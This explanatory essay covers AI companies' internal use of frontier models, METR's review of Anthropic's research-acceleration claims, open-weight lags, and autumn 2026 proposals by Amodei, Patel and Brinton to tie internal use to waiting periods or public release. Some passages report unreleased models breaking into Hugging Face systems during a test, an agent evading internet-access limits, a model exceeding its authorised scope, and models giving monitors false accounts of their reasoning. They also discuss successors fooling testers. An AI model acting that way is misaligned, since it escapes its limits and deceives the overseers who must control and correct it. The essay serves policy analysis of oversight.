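In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too crude to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had other evidence that Opus 4.6 could not do this work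 by itself.

By August Anthropic was reporting that AI made its research significantly faster, though it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the same day as its own larger assessment. METR had also seen a private version of the report, and it concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

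METR thought that Anthropic's February report had reached the right conclusion on poor evidence, and that its public August report had underestimated the acceleration. That doesn't prove Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A rate of progress is hard to estimate while it is changing, and some METR staff had not expected a large acceleration either. But a company that measures its own lead has reasons to report a low number to regulators and a high one to investors, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

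Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold is now in dispute. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. METR's confidence interval includes values above and below two, so the data are consistent with either answer. McCandlish promised that the company would report where it stood.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam questions the benchmarks by comparing forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecasts predict the length of task a model can complete, measured in human working time. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the length of task that models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Real work is messier than a test with a checkable answer, so a company that gains 30 points a year on an index may gain less in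 useful research than the score suggests.

This is a good reason to discount the doubling somewhat, but it doesn't directly contradict it. Naam's data come from other companies, and he compares them with very ambitious forecasts, while METR compared Anthropic with its own past. A company can miss the most ambitious forecasts and still move faster than it used to.

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and wasn't confident in its conclusion. Continued acceleration also depends on *r*, the return to research effort, which nobody has measured well.

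The second half of the condition, how fast competitors are speeding up, is mostly unknown. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. If OpenAI's internal models have helped it as much as Anthropic's have, both companies have sped up and neither has gained on the other, as in the last row of the earlier two-developer example. The evidence for a compounding lead over organisations that have no such models is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for one over OpenAI is weak.

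### How quickly OpenAI matched Mythos

OpenAI seems never to have been far behind Mythos Preview, at least in cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models can take over a simulated company network, which requires a chain of 32 steps. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole chain, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it within weeks.

Neither model finished the attack in more than three of its first ten attempts, which is too few to say which was better. The simulated network also had no defenders watching for intruders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected bank. But no earlier model had finished the attack. On this measure, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview was exclusive only briefly.

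Anthropic's lead was probably shorter than the public dates suggest. Its staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two months later but must have had it in-house before then. Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, described Mythos and a new OpenAI model code-named Spud as being of the same generation and in development at the same time. The lead may have been only weeks if measured from one company's internal use to the other's.

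Anthropic expected the rest of the industry to take longer. On 2 June it forecast that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, between December 2026 and June 2027. The forecast was too slow for OpenAI in cybersecurity, where GPT-5.5 had already reached parity. The window has only just opened for other companies, and neither a few months without an announcement nor a single good benchmark score would show whether the forecast was right. For example, Kimi K2.7 matched Fable in the tests that followed Amazon's bypass, but so did other weaker models.

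Anthropic's staff started using a model of this class in February, so if the forecast is right about those companies, the staff will have had one 9 to 15 months before the companies do. That is a long time if AI is doubling the rate of progress. It is also much longer than the lead over OpenAI, so giving a single figure for Anthropic's lead would be misleading.

### How far behind open-weight models are

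Universities, small companies and most governments can't build a frontier model, so for them a withheld model's lead may last until someone publishes the weights of an equally good one. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months on its general index. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks.

These periods are short compared with the four years of the American nuclear monopoly. The four-month open-weight lag is the same length as Brinton's average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models, but it is usually measured from a closed model's release, when a withheld model has already been in use for some time. An outsider waiting for open weights therefore has to wait through both periods.

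The public first got access to a model of Mythos's class on 9 June, three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did.

| Assumed open-weight lag after public release | Open equivalent arrives | Time since Anthropic's staff got access |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early October 2026 | 7.5 months |
| 7 months | Early January 2027 | 10.5 months |

These dates are illustrative and don't record when an open model matched Mythos. If the frontier advances 15 points a year, a 7.5-month lag is about 9 points. At 30 points a year, the same lag is nearly 19 points, so faster progress at the frontier would leave users of open models further behind even if the lag in months stayed the same.

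Another weakness of measured lags is that they cover only gaps that have already closed. Researchers count the months between a closed model first reaching a score and an open model matching it. If no open model has matched the score yet, they can't know how long the gap will last. A series of four-month lags therefore shows how quickly open models caught up with older systems, but catching up with the latest ones may take more or less time.

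Benchmarks can also overstate open models' abilities. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, and open models tend to score closer to the frontier on public tests than on private ones.

Withholding a model might also lengthen the lag. Some developers improve their models by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, and they can't start doing that with a withheld model until its public release. The lag would grow most if distillation accounts for much of their speed in catching up, but nobody knows how much it contributes.

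Developers of open-weight models also test their models before publishing them, so they have each one earlier than the public does. This partly offsets the previous correction. A company such as Moonshot, which makes Kimi, is therefore not as far behind Anthropic as a university that has to wait for the release.

### Weights without computing power

A university that downloads a model as good as Mythos Preview can retrain it and use it without safeguards. But the university doesn't gain much of the research power that Anthropic got from an equally capable model, because that power comes from running the model on an enormous scale.

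Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. As a rough illustration, Chan and colleagues' estimate implies that OpenAI could do about 20 million research tasks a day, while a university group with a ten-thousandth of that capacity could do about 2,000.

Two thousand tasks a day would still transform most university departments. A group studying proteins or medieval manuscripts might get nearly everything it wanted from a downloaded model. But a group trying to build a better AI model would need more, because many of its tasks would produce ideas that have to be tested by training a model. It would need chips for those experiments as well as for the agents that proposed them, and then money for a full training run.

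Downloaded weights also become outdated. Anthropic trained three new models between July and October, and each could help develop the next. A university can fine-tune its copy, but without a large training run it will mostly be improving a model that the leading companies have already replaced.

Open weights therefore spread the use of AI more than the ability to advance it. The outsiders whose research benefits most are those that already have large data centres, such as cloud companies, rival developers and a few governments. A university could benefit more from time on somebody else's chips than from getting the weights a few months sooner.

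## Proposals to tie developers' own use to public release, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 several people proposed rules on when a developer could use a new model in its own AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a legal waiting period after training. Dwarkesh Patel and Jacob Brinton wanted developers to release a model to the public before using it this way. The state and EU laws on internal use contain neither rule.

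### Why attention turned to internal use

In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face during a test, as Hiscott and Hendrycks recount in *AISN #78* (2026). OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and in late September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access.

OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training, so it could still benefit from the unreleased model. On 18 November the company said it had needed more time to bring GPT-6.1 Astra up to its safety standards, according to the business site Inc. Russia.

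Six days later Axios published Mills's report on the debate at Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use. Sources said some unreleased models were difficult or impossible to control in tests, and some gave human monitors a false account of their reasoning. Some people thought the companies could keep the best models to themselves and let outsiders benefit through products for businesses, science and mathematics.

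Politicians reacted quickly, although the sources were anonymous. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, had already argued in Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards should cover risky uses out of public view.

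### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November Amodei published an essay outlining a possible federal law. One of its five principles is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

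Amodei objects to only some uses of AI in AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him as noting that companies have for years used models for routine jobs, such as writing code to filter data. He wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI", recursive self-improvement without any human involvement or understanding. A wait would give people time to study each model before it helped build another. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

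The other principles would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Companies would also have to accept outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block training, internal use or public release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier", it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Safety and security research is exempt once the company confirms the model is safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

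Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Its researchers may therefore have to wait two weeks for a model while the public waits indefinitely. By itself, this combination would widen the gap between internal and public models.

Anthropic has slowed some of its internal work. It delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. It also moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay was to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it. Smaller research projects continued.

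### Public release first

Patel replied on 2 December that the waiting period was a good idea but that the public should have the model during it. Under his rule, a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. A version with safeguards would count, so Anthropic could have used Mythos in its research once Fable had been public for 90 days.

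Patel expects the rule to help developers learn from problems that customers find, show the public and governments how capable AI has become, and make it harder for the leading company to build up power out of sight. Without it, he worries that companies may come to prefer keeping their best models secret. If each release threatened another group of workers' jobs, it could provoke a public or government backlash, while using the same model internally might not.

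Brinton had proposed a simpler version on 24 November. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D*, he argues that companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal research. They could start using a model on the day of its release. Brinton doesn't think his rule would slow AI enough by itself, but he likes that it is clear and would do little harm to the companies' revenue.

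Both proposals resemble a recommendation from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. In mid-2026, AI Futures Notes suggested that companies release models before using them in AI research, at least when the models can automate all or nearly all of that research. It also advised against delaying public release unless companies slowed development and internal use too.

### One model under each rule

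Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and releases it to the public on 1 April. The table shows when the developer could start using it to build more capable models.

| Rule | AI research can begin | Research use before public release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 January | 90 days |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 15 January | 76 days |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 2 March to 1 April | 30 days to none |
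| Brinton's released models only | 1 April | None |
| Patel's 90 days after release | 30 June | None |

A 90-day wait and Brinton's rule produce the same date here only because the developer takes exactly 90 days to release the model. If the release is delayed until 1 October, Amodei's wait still ends by 1 April unless the agency extends it, and the developer can then use the model in its research for six months before the public gets it. Brinton's rule would make the developer wait until 1 October, and Patel's until 30 December.

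The proposals differ most on a model that the developer never releases. Amodei's rule would delay its use in research by two or three months, while Patel's and Brinton's would prohibit that use permanently. The developer would then have to release the model, train another one that it could release, or do its research with older models.

Anthropic finished training Model 2, one of the three unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined, in July. Under a 90-day wait, the company could have started using it in October to improve later models. Brinton's rule would have kept all three models out of Anthropic's AI research at least until METR's report came out.

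### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research?

Patel and Brinton argue that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use in AI research. Patel compares using such a model internally to deciding that a dog is too dangerous for the park, then leaving it at home with a baby.

This argument combines two risks. Strangers might misuse an obedient model, for example to attack a hospital's computers, or the model might misbehave and carry out such an attack without anyone asking it to. Keeping a model inside the company greatly reduces the risk of misuse, because the company can choose who uses it. It reduces the risk of misbehaviour much less, and may increase it if the model can edit training code or reach the company's most sensitive systems.

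Claude Mythos Preview was mainly a case of the first risk, since its cyber skills could have helped attackers even if it had followed every instruction. It could therefore have been too dangerous for the public but acceptable for vetted researchers. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to fit Patel's argument much better, because a model that exceeds its authority in tests could do more damage while helping to build its successor in a data centre than while working on a customer's spreadsheet.

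Patel replies that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before using the model to build another model. This isn't quite right, because telling a security researcher from a criminal among millions of customers is a hard problem that a company largely avoids by limiting access to its own staff.

He is more convincing about monitoring. If a company's monitors can't catch a customer using the model to make a bioweapon, they may also miss an agent tampering with the next model's training data. The company has some advantages in monitoring internal use, since it can record everything its own agents do and cut off their access. But a model that hides its reasoning, as some unreleased models reportedly do, would be harder to monitor in both internal and public use.

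AI Futures Notes gives another reason to worry about using models for AI research. A model that automates AI research helps determine the goals of its successors. If it has bad goals, it could pass them on, and a test just before the successor's public release might come too late. The successor might fool the testers, or be so useful that the company felt compelled to release it anyway.

A successful public release would not prove that a model was safe to use for AI research. Customers would use a version with safeguards, while the developer's staff might use one without them, and few customers would give it access to the training code of a frontier model. Ninety days of ordinary use could still expose strange behaviour that the company's tests had missed. AI Futures Notes accepts that internal use can also help a company assess a model's alignment, but prefers that models be used in lower-stakes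 settings before AI research.

Anthropic is currently withholding models mostly to prevent misuse, so Patel's safety argument gives only a limited reason to stop the company's researchers from using them. Someone more worried about concentrated power could still support his rule, because it would stop the company from gaining an advantage by using the models while everyone else waited.

### If public models refuse AI research

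Patel would let public models refuse to help with frontier machine-learning research. Otherwise, foreign competitors could use an American company's model to speed up their work while the company itself had to wait. But this exception would preserve much of the research advantage that his rule is supposed to reduce.

Developers A and B from the earlier invented example would each gain 15 capability points a year without AI. Older models make research 1.2 times as fast, and A's new model makes it 1.5 times as fast. As before, A finishes the new model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April, but it now uses an older model until the rule lets it switch to the new one. The table shows A's lead at the end of the year.

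| Rule | Public version refuses AI research | Public version helps with AI research |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 14 days | 4.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 60 days | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |
| 90 days, or Brinton's rule | 3.4 points | None |
| Patel's rule | 2.3 points | B leads by 1.1 points |

If the public model refuses to help B with research, Patel's rule roughly halves A's lead. Letting B use the model for research reduces the lead more, by 3.4 points, even with no rule about A's own use. Combining that access with Patel's rule puts B ahead, because B can use A's model for three months before A can. A company would have good reason to oppose such a rule, so getting one may require accepting some restriction on outsiders.

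The refusals could end on the day A starts using the new model for its own research. In this example, both developers would switch to the model on 30 June and be even at the end of the year. That would address Patel's concern about the waiting period, though it would let foreign developers use the model from July. The government could instead give vetted universities and domestic competitors a version that helps with AI research, but somebody would again have to choose who gets it.

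The example leaves out the ways B could benefit from a public model that refuses. For instance, B could train its own model on the answers, or use the public model for ordinary programming that supports its research. AI Futures Notes says this kind of help to other developers may be the biggest disadvantage of public release, because it speeds up AI progress generally. But the help also shrinks the leader's advantage, and AI Futures Notes tentatively concludes that the benefits of release are greater.

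### Pressure to release too early

Under a rule that depends on public release, each week a developer spends on safeguards delays its use of the model in research by a week. If the developer in the timeline released its model on 1 February instead of 1 April, Patel's rule would let it start using the model in research on 2 May instead of 30 June. The developer would gain almost two months by finishing its safeguards sooner, or by deciding that weaker ones were good enough.

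Patel says companies should take the time to build classifiers and monitors that stop users from making bioweapons or launching cyberattacks. His rule would need someone other than the company to decide when those safeguards were ready. Amodei's proposed system of mandatory testing could do this, since it would let the government block an unsafe release. A waiting period that starts when training ends creates less pressure to rush a release, because releasing early doesn't shorten it.

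Companies might also release a model in name only. They could charge a price that almost nobody would pay, limit each customer to a few questions a day, or set safeguards that block most useful work. To prevent this, a law would have to specify how many people must be able to use the model, at what price and for what kinds of work. Regulators already set terms like these for services such as electricity, but AI models and their prices change much faster.

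Such a rule would also have to define what counts as a new model. Amodei's wait covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might divide a large improvement into several updates that are each too small to count. A rule that covered every update would prevent this but could keep researchers waiting almost constantly.

### Competitors at home and abroad

A company that waits loses less time than the length of the wait, because its researchers keep working with the previous model. In the example, A works at 1.2 times the normal speed for 90 days instead of 1.5 times. It loses about 18 days of progress at the faster speed, and would lose more if the new model were a larger improvement.

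Even small losses matter in a close race. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

An American law would bind only American companies. Chinese developers could keep using their own new models immediately, and under Patel's rule they might also learn from American models that had to go on sale. Brinton still thinks his rule would let the United States keep its lead. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports bills to tighten controls on advanced chips. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, much longer than any American lead would last, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary.

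Domestic critics accuse Anthropic of asking the government to hold back its competitors. One mocked the company for missing its own schedule and then demanding that everyone else wait. Anthropic has an obvious conflict of interest, but METR's finding that its progress has roughly doubled makes it less likely that the company is only trying to catch up. A wait that applied only to models that advanced the frontier would restrict the leader most, because a competitor that only matched the leader might not have to wait.

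The costs of complying could, however, favor larger developers. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government testing and embedded evaluators much more easily than a smaller company trying to reach the frontier. Companies well behind the frontier would be exempt, but they would face these costs just as they became serious competitors.

### Checking what happens inside

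It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company's researchers used a model the week before it went on sale than to see when it went on sale. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic hasn't said that anyone outside the company will check its 14-day wait, or that it will publish a log of the jobs that used the model.

The exemption for safety work makes checking harder. Suppose researchers use a new model to find out why an older one ignores instructions. Fixing the problem makes the older model safer but also more useful, and the same fix may improve the next model's training. Anthropic currently decides for itself whether such work counts as safety work. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei raised the possibility of limits on using AI to improve AI, but thought they might be easier to evade than tests of how models behave, according to NDTV Profit.

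Companies have some of the tools they would need. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI has introduced Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs its models run and can stop them quickly. Anthropic has started to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A company could keep a new model on such a cluster during the waiting period, approve each safety project that used it, and let an outside evaluator inspect the records.

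That would work only if the evaluator could see enough, and Mowshowitz thinks companies withhold some promised access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that risk assessments will restrain a company that treats them as paperwork. An evaluator who found a violation would need a regulator willing to act on it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says little about how to control that regulator.

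No bill yet contains the speed limit. Amodei's essay names no bill text, sponsor or congressional committee for it, according to Tech Trenches. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, would have given the government much less power than the essay proposes. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That test would not have covered a company that quietly used a new model to extend its lead.

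### How much time the rules might buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much each measure would delay the full automation of AI research and the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

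These are median estimates, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The figures for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law that covered only major new models would probably delay the milestones by less.

By contrast, he estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. The company can keep doing research during those weeks, so it may recover most of the lost time later. The 14-day wait has attracted less attention than the training delay but would slow AI development more if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of very rapid progress.

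Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. He is more enthusiastic about capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. The cap would apply whichever model did the work, so a company couldn't avoid it by relabelling a model or project. He would go further still and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tried to negotiate a slowdown with China. If those talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead.
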